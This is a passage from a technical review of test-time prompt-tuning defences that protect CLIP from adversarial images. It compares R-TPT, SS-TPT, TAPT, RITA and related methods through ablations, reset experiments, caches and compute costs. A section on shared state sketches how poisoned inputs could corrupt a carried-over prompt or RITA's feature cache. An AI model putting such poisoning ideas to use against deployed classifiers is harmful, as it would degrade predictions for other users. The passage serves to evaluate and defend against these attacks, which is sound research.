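Reliability and suitability both depend on the assumption that good views lie close together and bad ones are scattered. This assumption fails when several corrupted views form a dense group, as Kim and Um acknowledge.

A minority of corrupted views can score higher than the good views if they are more similar to each other. Suppose corrupted views have a similarity of 0.95 with each other, good views have 0.80 with each other, and the similarity between the two groups is 0.50. With 64 views and $K = 10$, R-TPT uses only each view's ten nearest neighbours, so 11 corrupted views are enough for each of them to get a reliability of 0.95, while the good views get 0.80. SS-TPT's suitability averages over all the other views, which favours the larger group, but 26 corrupted views would still score higher than the 38 good ones.

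Such a group could arise if a perturbation survives cropping and moves many crops towards the same wrong class. It could also arise without an attack, for example if many crops of a photograph of a small bird show only sky. These crops look alike, and CLIP's prediction for each may hardly change when the crop is slightly altered, but neither score measures whether the object is present.

This may partly explain why weighting doesn't solve the problem with satellite images. In Kim and Um's tests on EuroSAT with ViT-B/16, R-TPT and SS-TPT both reached 34.1% clean accuracy, about five points above plain averaging but eight below undefended CLIP. Kim and Um suggest that future methods could also check whether local regions behave consistently across views.

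### What R-TPT's prompt update contributes

Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT with and without the prompt update for three ways of making the prediction, using ResNet-50 and an attack budget of 1/255. The smaller datasets are the usual eight, and the ImageNet columns show averages over ImageNet and its four variants.

| Prompt update | Prediction from | Eight datasets, clean | Eight datasets, attacked | ImageNet sets, clean | ImageNet sets, attacked |
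|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Original view | 53.2% | 2.4% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| Yes | Original view | 55.2% | 3.6% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| No | Plain average | 50.6% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Yes | Plain average | 53.3% | 44.3% | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| No | Weighted average | 51.6% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Weighted average | 53.7% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 35.4% |

Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from using the augmented views. On the eight datasets, full R-TPT's robust accuracy is 43.4 points higher than undefended CLIP's. Plain averaging provides 38.9 of those points, or 90%, and weighted averaging without tuning provides 97%. Aircraft again adds about two points to each robust accuracy for the eight datasets, but this has little effect on the differences.

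How much the prompt update helps depends on how the system makes its prediction. It adds 1.2 points of robust accuracy when the prediction comes from the original image, 3.0 when it comes from a plain average of the views and 1.5 when it comes from a weighted average. On the ImageNet sets, the corresponding gains are 0.4, 4.7 and 2.0 points. A small change to the prompt can rarely correct the prediction from the attacked original, but it can change the predicted class when an average is almost evenly split.

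Weighting the views can also change which class such an average predicts, so its effect overlaps with that of prompt tuning. On the eight datasets, adding either weights or the prompt update to plain averaging gives 44.3%. If the two gains added up in full, using both would give 47.3%, but it gives 45.8%. So weighting would probably also have corrected some of the images that tuning corrects.

The 1.5-point gain is small but unlikely to be due only to the choice of test images. The eight datasets contain about 33,500 images, and sampling error in their average accuracy should be around 0.3 points. But Sheng and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the variation from random augmentations is unknown.

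The stronger reason to update the prompt is that it improves accuracy on clean images. On the eight datasets, plain averaging reduces clean accuracy from 53.2% to 50.6%. Weighting alone brings it back up to 51.6%, and the prompt update restores it to 53.3%. On the ImageNet sets, averaging lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and the update raises it by 4.0, which makes the defended system more accurate than CLIP.

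This matters because most deployed systems probably receive few attacked images. On the eight-dataset averages, plain averaging is more accurate overall than undefended CLIP only if more than about 6% of inputs are attacked. For weighted averaging without tuning, the threshold is about 4%. Full R-TPT is more accurate than CLIP at any proportion because its clean accuracy is also slightly higher.

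MTA also kept clean accuracy without prompt tuning. It reached 54.1% on the same eight datasets, slightly above R-TPT, but its robust accuracy was only 30.6%. Averaging over the views still lowers clean accuracy after tuning. With a tuned prompt, accuracy on clean images was 55.2% when only the original was classified and 53.3% when all the views were used. R-TPT has a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any untuned method in its comparison.

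Sheng and colleagues didn't repeat the ablation on a vision transformer, where the result might differ. Averaged over the seven datasets other than Aircraft, R-TPT is more robust than plain averaging by 5.1 points with ResNet-50, 8.6 with ViT-B/16 and 7.6 with ViT-L/14, which faced stronger attacks. Either the prompt update or the view weights must contribute more on these models, but the published averages don't show which.

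### What SS-TPT's ablation leaves out

Kim and Um separately tested the consistency term in SS-TPT's loss and the weighted prediction, with weights based on stability, suitability or both. The next table gives average robust accuracy over ten datasets, using ResNet-50, 16 views and a budget of 1/255. Without either component, robust accuracy was 40.8%.

| Weights based on | Consistency term only | Weighted prediction only | Both |
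|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 41.5% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Suitability | 42.0% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Stability and suitability | 42.0% | 45.5% | 46.8% |

On its own, the weighted prediction adds 4.7 points and the consistency term adds 1.2. Using both adds 6.0 points, about the sum of the two gains. Once the method has suitability, stability adds only 0.1 points to the weighted prediction alone and 0.5 to the full method. It improves clean accuracy more, raising the full method from 53.6% to 55.1%.

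These results don't show what prompt tuning adds, because the version without either component almost certainly still tunes the prompt by minimising pointwise entropy. Kim and Um's untuned baseline, plain averaging, scored 34.2% in the same setting. The entropy update could account for the 6.6-point difference from 40.8%, though that would be more than twice its effect on plain averaging in R-TPT's ablation. But Kim and Um say in one place that the baseline averages predictions and in another that it averages logits. If it averages logits, the attacked original image may lower its score, and some of the difference would not come from tuning.

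The same uncertainty affects their results with ViT-B/16 at 4/255, where plain averaging scored 20.0%, R-TPT 39.1% and SS-TPT 41.1%. An attack this strong can produce very large logits on the original image, which counts for more in an average of 16 views than in one of 64. Crediting the whole 19-point gap between plain averaging and R-TPT to the prompt and the weights would be misleading without checking how the baseline combines its views.

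Using only one augmented view gives a cleaner comparison between R-TPT and plain averaging. Each of the two views is then the other's only neighbour, so R-TPT weights them equally, as plain averaging does. R-TPT still scored 10.1% under attack, while plain averaging scored 3.2%. The main remaining difference is the prompt update. It probably helps by making CLIP more confident in its prediction for the augmented view, since the correct class can win only if that prediction outweighs a very confident one for the original. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 53.0% and 53.1%.

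SS-TPT reached 25.8% in that test. Two views also have equal suitability, so SS-TPT's advantage must come mainly from stability. After rescaling, the more stable view scores 1 for stability and the other scores 0, which gives the more stable view about 92% of the weight. Stability is therefore very useful with two views, but it adds little with 16. With 63 augmented views, weighting by quality seems to lose most of its advantage. SS-TPT averages 50.4% over the seven datasets other than Aircraft, almost the same as R-TPT's 49.9% in Sheng and colleagues' experiments.

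### Tuning without combining views

Prompt tuning alone can help more if the attack leaves the image feature closer to its correct class. When Sheng and colleagues attacked TeCoA, the adversarially trained copy of CLIP, using TeCoA's own weights, TPT added 4.0 points of robust accuracy while predicting from the original image alone. Plain averaging added 6.7 points and R-TPT added 8.6. Tuning alone thus provided nearly half of R-TPT's improvement, compared with less than 3% on ordinary CLIP.

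Plain averaging lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points on this model, while TPT lowered it by only 0.7. Tuning the prompt and predicting from the original image may therefore be a reasonable compromise for someone who has to start from an adversarially trained model. R-TPT's advantage over plain averaging also seems to depend on the number of views. With 16 views of each image, Kim and Um measured robust accuracies on TeCoA of 17.4% for plain averaging, 17.5% for R-TPT, and 18.1% for SS-TPT.

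Shifting the image feature with a visual prompt wasn't an adequate substitute for averaging the augmented views either, at least without adversarial training. Kim and Um ran TAPT on ViT-B/16 with its stored statistics but without its adversarially trained starting prompt. It averaged 11.4% accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255, compared with 20.0% for plain averaging. This supports the suspicion that much of TAPT's robustness comes from labelled training before deployment, although the budget was four times larger than in TAPT's main experiments.

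## Resetting the prompt or keeping information between inputs

TPT and most of its successors reset the prompt after every image, so no prediction depends on earlier inputs. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a benchmark of test-time adaptation for models like CLIP, calls such methods episodic. A defence could instead tune one prompt on a small batch, or carry a tuned prompt or stored image features from one image to the next. This could help because a single image gives little evidence to tune on, and consecutive images often have something in common, such as the camera or the type of object. But an error on one image can then affect the others.

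Wang and colleagues write that TAPT resets its prompt before each new "sample or batch", but they define its loss for one image and report no results for batches. A batch version should compute the marginal entropy separately for each image, because averaging the predictions for views of a dog and views of a cat would push both images towards the same class. The comparison with stored statistics might work better on a batch, since the average feature of 32 different images should resemble the ImageNet average more closely than the average of six crops of one image would.

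### TAPT's reset experiment

Wang and colleagues also tested resetting the prompt only after every N images. Between resets, each update started from the prompt left by the previous image. The table gives robust accuracy. TAPT's figures match its results for ViT-B/16 with independent prompts, under PGD with a budget of 1/255. *TAME* repeats the experiment on ImageNet only.

| Images between resets | TAPT, ImageNet | TAPT, ten other datasets | TAME, ImageNet |
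|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.92% | 47.85% | 61.70% |
| 2 | 50.20% | 47.91% | 61.93% |
| 4 | 50.69% | 47.91% | 62.24% |
| 8 | 51.14% | 47.53% | 62.51% |
| 16 | 51.49% | 46.39% | 62.68% |
| 32 | 51.62% | 44.50% | 62.76% |
| Never reset | 0.48% | 3.79% | 0.14% |

Resetting TAPT's prompt every 32 images instead of every image raises its score by 1.7 points on ImageNet but lowers it by 3.4 points on the other datasets. One possible reason is that each update pulls the image features towards TAPT's ImageNet statistics, and the accumulated pull may not suit satellite images or textures. The order of the images could also matter, because a prompt that drifts towards the current class would look more accurate on images sorted by class than on shuffled ones. Wang and colleagues don't specify the order.

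Without any resets, TAPT's accuracies of 0.48% and 3.79% are below the 1.4% and 4.8% of undefended CLIP, and far below the 24.3% and 22.5% that TAPT's starting prompt achieves with no tuning at test time. TAME's accuracy without resets is 0.14%, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Wang and colleagues don't mention this collapse in their discussion. They write that continuous adaptation without frequent resets can further improve robust accuracy, but this is true only of ImageNet and only up to the 32 images they tried. They still recommend a reset after every image, because carrying the prompt forward would let an attacker poison it with inputs designed to spoil the predictions for later ones. They did not test such an attack. The advice is sound even without that test, because in their own table longer intervals bring a small gain on one dataset, a larger loss on the others and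 eventually total failure.

*TAME* acknowledges the collapse and suggests error accumulation or poisoning as the cause. Deliberate poisoning can't explain it, since the attacks in this experiment were designed to make CLIP misclassify each image, not to damage the prompt. Every image in the stream was attacked, so the experiment doesn't show how well a prompt carried between inputs would work on mostly clean images.

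### Why a carried prompt collapses

In *DynaPrompt*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025) found the same collapse without an attacker. They ran TPT on ImageNet-A without resetting the prompt and measured accuracy in blocks of 200 images. Accuracy started close to that of ordinary TPT and fell almost to 0%.

They blame the entropy loss. When CLIP misclassifies an image, the update can make the prompt favour the wrong class slightly more, and the next image starts from that prompt. Eventually the prompt produces wrong predictions with very low entropy, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to correct them.

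Xiao and colleagues checked this explanation by using the true labels to skip the update whenever the prediction was wrong. Accuracy became much more stable and exceeded TPT's. Earlier images therefore contain useful information, and the updates on misclassified images cause most of the harm. A real defence has no true labels, so it cannot skip these updates, which are common under attack.

DynaPrompt, the method Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps a buffer of several prompts and updates only those that seem suitable for the current image. A prompt has to pass two tests. Its average prediction over the selected views must have no more entropy than the starting prompt's, and the following difference must be at least as large as the starting prompt's:

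$$D = p(c^* \mid \text{original}) - p(c^* \mid \text{selected views}).$$

Here $c^*$ is the class that the prompt predicts for the original view. A collapsed prompt gives nearly the same prediction whatever the image shows, so its difference is small. If no prompt passes, DynaPrompt adds a fresh copy of the starting prompt and, when the buffer is full, deletes the least active prompt.

The second test would probably work badly on attacked images. If the starting prompt gives the attacker's class 98% on the original image and 40% on the selected views, the difference is 58 points. A better prompt that gave the correct class 70% on both would have a difference of zero, so DynaPrompt would reject it. Xiao and colleagues designed the test for natural changes in the images, where a large difference doesn't usually indicate an attack.

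### RITA: matching a set of views to a set of prompts

RITA, the ICML 2026 defence by Zhu and colleagues, carries image features forward instead of a prompt. It also has a different way of scoring a single image. Each image has 64 views, including the original, and each class has four prompts, with descriptions of the class from a large language model. RITA treats the views and a class's prompts as two distributions, in which every view has a weight of $1/N$ and every prompt a weight of $1/M$. It then measures how cheaply it could move the weight from the views to the prompts, a calculation called optimal transport:

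$$d(\mathbb{P}, \mathbb{Q}_k) = \min_{T}\; \sum_{n,m} T_{nm}\left(1-\cos(f_n, g_k^m)\right) - \lambda\, h(T), \qquad h(T) = -\sum_{n,m} T_{nm}\log T_{nm}.$$

$\mathbb{P}$ is the distribution of views, $\mathbb{Q}_k$ is the distribution of prompts for class $k$, and $T_{nm}$ is the weight moved from view $n$ to prompt $m$. Moving weight adds little to the distance when the view's feature $f_n$ is similar to the prompt's feature $g_k^m$. All of each view's weight must be moved, and each prompt must receive exactly its share. The entropy term $h(T)$ favours spreading the weight over many pairs, which lets the fast Sinkhorn algorithm find the solution. Without the cache, RITA predicts the class with the smallest distance.

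For example, suppose that a photograph of a dog has two views, one of the head and one of the body, and that each class has two prompts. The cosine similarities are:

| View | Dog prompt about the head | Dog prompt about the body | First cat prompt | Second cat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Body | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The average similarity is 0.250 for dog and 0.265 for cat, so averaging incorrectly predicts cat. Optimal transport can match the head view to the prompt about the head and the body view to the prompt about the body. With $\lambda = 0$, the distance is 1 − (0.30 + 0.28)/2 = 0.71 for dog and 1 − (0.27 + 0.27)/2 = 0.73 for cat, so RITA would predict dog.

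The value of $\lambda$ matters because CLIP's similarities differ by only a few hundredths. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the distances are 0.703 for dog and 0.720 for cat, so the prediction is still dog, which is correct. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 0.604 and 0.596, so the prediction changes to cat. This happens because the entropy term spreads the weight almost evenly, which makes the calculation close to plain averaging of similarities. Zhu and colleagues' published settings don't include $\lambda$.

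Zhu and colleagues say that this score reduces the influence of outliers, but RITA must move each view's full weight of $1/N$, so it can't exclude an attacked original or a background crop. With only one prompt per class, there would be only one way to move the weight, and the distance would be 1 minus the average similarity. RITA would then choose the same class as averaging the logits. Any advantage over averaging must come from different views matching different prompts.

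They also argue on theoretical grounds that methods which compare only the means leave an attacker free to distort the spread of the features. For Gaussian distributions, the squared transport distance equals the squared distance between the two means plus a term for the mismatch between the covariances, and these methods omit the second term.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that an attack changes RITA's score any less. When $\lambda = 0$, the distance is 1 minus the average similarity, minus a bonus for views and prompts that vary in the same way. In the example, the bonus is 0.04 for dog and 0.005 for cat. An attack that changed how the views vary could change this bonus too.

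It is unclear what prompt tuning contributes to RITA. Zhu and colleagues say they take one AdamW step on the prompts for each image, but they don't give a loss for this step, and their algorithm computes the text features once and never updates them. They compared different numbers of steps and found the highest robust accuracy at two, but their zero-step result is for undefended CLIP, so the comparison doesn't show how RITA performs without tuning.

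### RITA's cache of earlier views

RITA stores image features in a separate cache for each class. For each new image, it does the following:

1. Average each view's similarity to the prompts of each class, and convert the averages into probabilities.
2. If a view's entropy is at most 0.8, store its feature under the class it favours. When that class's cache is full, the new feature replaces the stored one with the highest entropy, provided that its own entropy is lower.
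3. Rotate each class's stored features towards the class's text features.
4. Compute the transport distance from the current views to each class's rotated features, whose distribution is $\tilde{\mathbb{Q}}_k$.
5. Add this distance to the distance from the prompts, with a weight $\alpha$, and choose the class with the lowest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \left[d(\mathbb{P}, \mathbb{Q}_k) + \alpha\, d(\mathbb{P}, \tilde{\mathbb{Q}}_k)\right].$$

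Step 3 is there because CLIP's image features and text features tend to lie in different parts of the shared space. RITA finds the rotation by solving an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which looks for the rotation or reflection that brings one set of points closest to another:

$$W_k = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \left\|X_k W - \mathbf{1}\,\bar{g}_k^\top\right\|_F^2 .$$

The rows of $X_k$ are the stored features of class $k$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $\bar{g}_k$ is the average text feature of the class.

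This formula discards much of what the cache could add. Every stored feature has the same target, $\bar{g}_k$, so the best rotation turns the average stored feature to point in that direction. If the dog cache contained only views of cats, the rotation would still point their average exactly at the text for dog. The formula also doesn't determine how the features should be arranged around that average. Fitting one rotation to all the classes together would avoid the first problem, because it would preserve the angles between classes.

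The formula for the probabilities in step 1 also can't be right as printed, because it doesn't divide the similarities by CLIP's temperature. With ten classes, a view with a similarity of 0.30 to one class and 0.20 to the rest would have a top probability of only 11% and an entropy of 2.30, which is too high for it to ever enter the cache. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 raises the top probability to over 99.9%.

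The algorithm also gives a class with an empty cache a distance of 0, the best possible match. A class with stored features would typically have a distance of around 0.7, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the empty class would gain an advantage of about 0.07, several times the gap between dog and cat in the example. Because RITA fills the cache before it predicts, the class that the confident views favour would lose this advantage first. Zhu and colleagues' code presumably handles both cases differently. Anyone reimplementing the method should include the temperature and leave the cache out of the score until every class has stored features.

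The rule for replacing features is a more basic weakness. An attacked original image will often pass the confidence filter and enter the wrong cache. Only a view with even lower entropy can then replace it, no matter how long it has been there.

Caches can deteriorate even without an attack. *Efficient Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced TDA, which stores low-entropy image features with the labels CLIP predicts for them. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) found that the accuracy of the samples in such caches fell considerably during testing for existing methods. *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) identified wrong labels as a key reason these methods do worse than ones that have a few labelled examples.

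### What the cache adds

Zhu and colleagues tested the two distances separately on ViT-B/32 at a budget of 1/255:

| Distances used | Eight datasets, clean | Eight datasets, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 57.0% | 49.4% | 63.9% | 52.3% |
| Cache only | 39.7% | 27.1% | 20.2% | 29.6% |
| Both | 57.9% | 55.0% | 64.8% | 52.7% |

According to this table, the cache raises average robust accuracy on the eight datasets by 5.6 points, to 55.0%, but the 55.0% is probably a mistake. Zhu and colleagues' main results give 49.7% for the same model and budget, which is the correct average of the eight individual figures. The figure printed next to that average, for human actions, is 55.0%. If 49.7% is right, the cache adds only 0.3 points, similar to its 0.4-point gain on ImageNet.

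Other numbers in this experiment are also doubtful. The cache-only version is more accurate on attacked ImageNet images than on clean ones, which Zhu and colleagues don't explain. They compare this version with undefended CLIP's accuracy of 47.8% on clean images and 3.2% on attacked ones, but those figures are averages over four variants of ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, they report 62.0% and 0.7% for CLIP.

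In a separate test on ViT-B/16, they varied $\alpha$ on textures and ImageNet. Accuracy rose most between 0 and 0.1 and then almost levelled off. This suggests that the cache helps a little and that its exact weight isn't critical.

The cache also conflicts with the protocol that Zhu and colleagues describe, in which all methods adapt to and predict each image independently, "without access to other test samples". Their algorithm creates the cache once, before the first image, and they write in their lay summary that RITA stores information from previous test examples. RITA would follow the protocol only if it emptied the cache after every image, which would defeat the cache's purpose.

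According to their appendix, all methods used the same CLIP model and augmentations, and the attacks were computed on the original CLIP. The appendix doesn't mention giving the other methods a cache. It also says that no method used foundation models or additional knowledge, although RITA's class descriptions come from a language model. RITA therefore seems to have had two sources of information the other methods lacked.

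The cache probably made little difference to the ranking, since RITA without it still scored 49.4% under attack, compared with 48.3% for plain averaging. The descriptions could matter more, and a fair test would use them with plain averaging too.

### Poisoning through shared state

If one input changes something that another input uses, an attacker can exploit it. Wu, Jia and colleagues demonstrated this for batches in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). Many adaptation methods recompute a network's normalisation statistics, the means and variances that rescale its internal values, from the current batch, so each image affects how the network processes the others. Wu and colleagues' attack inserts a small fraction of malicious images into a batch to change the predictions for other people's unaltered images. Securing one's own images or training on trustworthy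 data doesn't prevent this.

Poisoned inputs can also affect a model over time. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) attacked four methods that keep adapting a model as inputs arrive: TTT, DUA, TENT and RPL. TENT, for instance, updates normalisation layers to reduce the entropy of each batch. The attacker could not choose where in the stream the poisoned inputs appeared. The experiments spread them evenly among ordinary inputs, or put ordinary inputs before or after them. A low proportion of poisoned inputs significantly reduced accuracy. *MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defence for such methods, found that an earlier defence against this kind of poisoning had limited effect.

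These results may exaggerate the practical danger. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that this can happen when the attacker has unrealistic advantages, such as full access to the model or to other users' data. But inputs can be harmful even without an attacker. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that most adaptation methods did worse than unadapted CLIP on streams containing unsuitable images, even when a filter removed many of those images before the update.

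Prompt-based defences for CLIP keep the encoders frozen, so an attacker could affect the classification of other images only through a shared prompt or cache. If the defence tunes one prompt on a batch, a malicious image can influence the direction of the update. It has less influence on the size, because one step in TAPT changes each prompt value by only about 0.0005. The update would mainly affect images that were already close to a decision boundary.

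Carrying the prompt forward from one image to the next removes this limit. A run of 32 malicious images could move a value in the prompt by about 0.016, and a thousand images without a reset could move it by 0.5. Frequent resets reduce the damage but don't prevent it, because images that follow the malicious ones still use the altered prompt until the next reset.

The images that fool CLIP most completely may not be the best ones for poisoning, because views with near-certain predictions barely change the prompt. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* also distinguishes ordinary adversarial examples, which are designed to change their own predictions, from poisoned inputs, which are designed to harm later predictions.

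RITA's cache is vulnerable to a different attack. An attacker could send images whose views CLIP assigns to one class with high confidence but whose features differ widely. These features would tend to stay in that class's cache, and a single image could supply up to 64 of them. The rotation as printed would still turn their average towards the class text, but the average of scattered features is shorter. The class would therefore appear to be a poorer match for later images, although the small weight $\alpha$ limits this effect.

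No one appears to have published a poisoning test of TAPT, TAME, RITA or any other prompt-based defence for CLIP. Such a test would mix a few malicious images into a stream of clean ones and measure accuracy on the clean images alone. The experiments with TAPT's reset interval and RITA's cache measured robust accuracy on streams in which every image was attacked, so they don't show how malicious images affect predictions on clean ones. Defences that reset the prompt after every image and store nothing don't need this test, because one user's input can't affect another's prediction.

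## Cost per query

A defence that resets the prompt has to repeat the whole adaptation for every image. In ordinary use, most of that computation goes to unattacked images. The amount of computation depends on the number of views and, for methods that tune a text prompt, on the number of classes.

### Counting the encodings

Ordinary CLIP encodes one image and compares its feature with text features that it computed earlier and stored. TPT and R-TPT do much more for an image with $N$ augmented views and $C$ classes:

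1. Encode the original and the augmented views, which takes $N+1$ image encodings.
2. Encode the $C$ class texts with the starting prompt, compute the loss and run a backward pass through the text encoder to find the prompt's gradient.
3. Update the prompt and encode the $C$ class texts again.
4. Compare the new text features with the image features from step 1, which a text prompt can't change.

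With 63 augmented views, each query on the texture dataset (47 classes) requires 64 image encodings, 94 text encodings and a backward pass through 47 of the text encodings. ImageNet (1,000 classes) also requires 64 image encodings, but 2,000 text encodings and a backward pass through 1,000 of them.

A rough estimate puts these on one scale. The work in a transformer is about proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights they pass through. ViT-B/16 passes 197 tokens through about 85 million weights, and its text encoder passes 77 tokens through about 38 million, so a text encoding costs about a sixth as much as an image encoding. A backward pass through frozen weights costs about as much as a forward pass. Each class therefore adds three passes at a sixth of an image encoding each, and the total is

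$$\text{cost} \approx (N+1) + \frac{C}{2} \quad \text{image encodings}.$$

Each query takes about as much compute as 88 image encodings for textures and 564 for ImageNet, compared with one for ordinary CLIP. With 64 views, processing the text takes more compute than processing the images once there are more than about 128 classes.

The next table gives the same estimate for other methods on ViT-B/16. TAPT's figures assume its backward pass covers only the six views selected for tuning.

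| Method | Augmented views | Cost with 47 classes | Cost with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain averaging | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| TPT or R-TPT | 63 | 88 | 564 |
| SS-TPT | 15 | 56 | 532 |
| TAPT, visual prompt only | 63 | 71 | 71 |
| TAPT, independent prompts | 63 | 95 | 571 |

SS-TPT encodes a slightly altered copy of every view to measure stability, which doubles the number of images it encodes. With 15 augmented views, it encodes 32 images, half of the 64 that R-TPT encodes with 63 augmented views.

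TAPT's visual prompt changes the image features, so the gradient has to pass back through the image encoder, and TAPT has to encode the original image again after the update. If the text prompts stay handwritten, their features can be stored, as in ordinary CLIP, so the visual-only design needs about the same computation for any number of classes. On ImageNet, it needs roughly an eighth of the computation of the independent design. The independent design was about five points more robust under AutoAttack on average.

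RITA's optimal transport adds little computation, since each class needs only a small calculation with 64 views and four prompts. Encoding the prompts could take far more. ImageNet requires 8,000 text encodings per image if RITA re-encodes all four prompts for each class after a tuning step, but none per image if it computes the text features once, as its published algorithm does.

### Memory

Kim and Um measured peak GPU memory on Caltech101 with 15 augmented views. CLIP used 893 MB and plain averaging used 941 MB, while TPT, R-TPT and SS-TPT each used 2,355 MB. Kim and Um attribute the increase to the optimiser's buffers, but this can't be the main reason, because an Adam-type optimiser keeps only two extra numbers for each of the prompt's roughly two thousand values, which takes about 16 kB.

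The other 1.4 GB is probably the text encoder's intermediate results, which the backward pass needs for every class. This would also explain why SS-TPT has the same peak as R-TPT despite encoding twice as many images. Going from one view to 16 added only 49 MB to plain averaging, so using fewer views, as Kim and Um suggest, would probably save little memory. The number of classes should matter much more. If memory grows in proportion to it, the same code would need about 14 GB for ImageNet.

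TAPT used 3,649 MB, which is consistent with it also having to store the image encoder's intermediate results. This figure may not be comparable with the rest, because Kim and Um label these measurements as ResNet-50 results but write elsewhere that they ran TAPT only on ViT-B/16.

### Published timings

Kim and Um also timed the methods on an A100 GPU, processing one image at a time with ResNet-50. The next table gives their results for Caltech101, with robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255. TTC and DOC defend by adding a counter-perturbation to the image instead of tuning a prompt.

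| Method | Augmented views | Time per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 0.43 s | 5.2% |
| TTC | 0 | 0.49 s | 47.4% |
| DOC | 0 | 0.55 s | 46.7% |
| SS-TPT | 15 | 0.74 s | 81.0% |
| Plain averaging | 63 | 1.38 s | 74.8% |
| TPT | 63 | 1.45 s | 7.0% |
| R-TPT | 63 | 1.67 s | 79.8% |

The Caltech101 results overstate how much accuracy TTC and DOC generally provide for their compute. Over ten datasets, their robust accuracy averages under 14% with ResNet-50, and under 6% with ViT-B/16 at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

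R-TPT takes 1.24 seconds longer than CLIP, and most of that time goes to processing augmented views rather than tuning the prompt. Plain averaging, which tunes nothing, already takes 0.95 seconds longer than CLIP, or about 15 milliseconds per augmented view. At that rate, CLIP with 15 augmented views would take about 0.66 seconds, which leaves only 0.08 seconds for SS-TPT's second set of encodings, its prompt update and its weights. SS-TPT's scoring can only add work, so it is faster than R-TPT in this test because it uses a quarter as many augmented views.

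R-TPT also takes 0.22 seconds longer than TPT, although computing its weights should take almost no time. This may be because the code encodes all 64 views again after the prompt update, which isn't necessary when only the text prompt has changed.

Other papers report quite different times. Sheng and colleagues ran R-TPT on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, using an RTX 3090. It took 0.58 seconds per image with 64 views, 0.28 with 32 and 0.20 with 16. Zhu and colleagues used ViT-B/16 and report averages over eight datasets of 1.20 seconds per image for MTA, 1.52 for TPT, 1.70 for R-TPT and 1.76 for RITA. They describe RITA's single tuning step as efficient enough for real-time inference, but 1.76 seconds per image is too slow for video.

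These times can't be ranked across papers. With 64 views, R-TPT takes 0.58 seconds in one paper and 1.67 in another, even though the slower result comes from the A100, generally the faster GPU. The datasets have almost the same number of classes, so text encoding doesn't explain the gap either. Loading images, creating augmented views and the choice of what to time could all matter more than the method. Kim and Um's 0.43 seconds for CLIP alone must be mostly overhead of this kind, because an A100 can run a ResNet-50 on one image in milliseconds.

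TAPT's published times have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that TAPT adds 0.095 seconds per image with visual prompts, 0.166 with joint prompts and 0.165 with independent prompts, also on an A100. In Kim and Um's test, TPT adds 1.02 seconds to CLIP with the same number of views, even though it computes less than TAPT. Wang and colleagues may have timed the adaptation but not the creation of the views. The extra 0.07 seconds for the joint and independent designs is probably time spent on the text encoder.

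Timing one image at a time also understates how much the defences would slow a busy server. R-TPT encodes 64 views of each image, while CLIP encodes one, but R-TPT takes only about four times as long in Kim and Um's test because a GPU can process the views in parallel and much of the time is overhead. Without R-TPT, a server with many users could use the same GPU to process 64 different people's images in parallel, so adding R-TPT would reduce the number of images classified per second by much more than a factor of four.

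Sheng and colleagues compare R-TPT's running time with the time needed to train a prompt in advance. Adversarially training a prompt for TeCoA on UCF101, with four labelled images per class, took 208 seconds. In that time, R-TPT can process about 360 images with 64 views each, or about 1,040 with 16 views each. A service that handles one fixed task would soon process more images than that. However, the comparison leaves out the time for labelling and for TeCoA's own adversarial training, and each new task requires training a new prompt.

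### How many views are enough

In Sheng and colleagues' test, reducing the number of views from 64 to 16 cut the time by about two-thirds and lowered robust accuracy by only one point, from 41.0% to 40.0%. With 32 views, accuracy was 40.8%. Kim and Um report a much larger loss for R-TPT on Caltech101, from 79.8% with 63 augmented views to 69.3% with 15.

The two tests used different models and perturbation budgets. Kim and Um used ResNet-50 at 1/255. Sheng and colleagues don't name the model in their timing test, but the accuracy with 64 views matches their result for ViT-B/32 at 4/255. The two papers' main results suggest that this difference affects how much accuracy is lost with fewer views more than the dataset does. With ResNet-50, R-TPT's robust accuracy on UCF101 is 50.9% with 63 augmented views and 40.5% with 15, about the same loss as on Caltech101. With ViT-B/16 at 4/255, it falls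 only from 43.2% to 40.7%. Over the seven datasets other than Aircraft, the loss is 7.1 points with ResNet-50 and 2.4 with ViT-B/16.

Some of the ten-point loss between 63 and 15 augmented views may come from differences in the attacks. Kim and Um's figures for R-TPT and plain averaging with 63 views are identical to those published earlier by Sheng and colleagues, on both Caltech101 and textures. But undefended CLIP scores 5.2% under attack on Caltech101 in Kim and Um's paper and 2.6% in Sheng and colleagues' paper. That score doesn't depend on augmented views, so the two papers probably used different attack runs. If the results for 63 and 15 views come from different runs, the number of views doesn't explain the whole loss.

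The next table gives average robust accuracy over the same seven datasets for ResNet-50 at 1/255, calculated from the individual results. The figures for R-TPT and plain averaging with 63 views come from Sheng and colleagues, and the rest come from Kim and Um.

| Augmented views | Plain averaging | R-TPT | SS-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 11.2% | 27.8% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| 63 | 44.8% | 49.9% | 50.4% |

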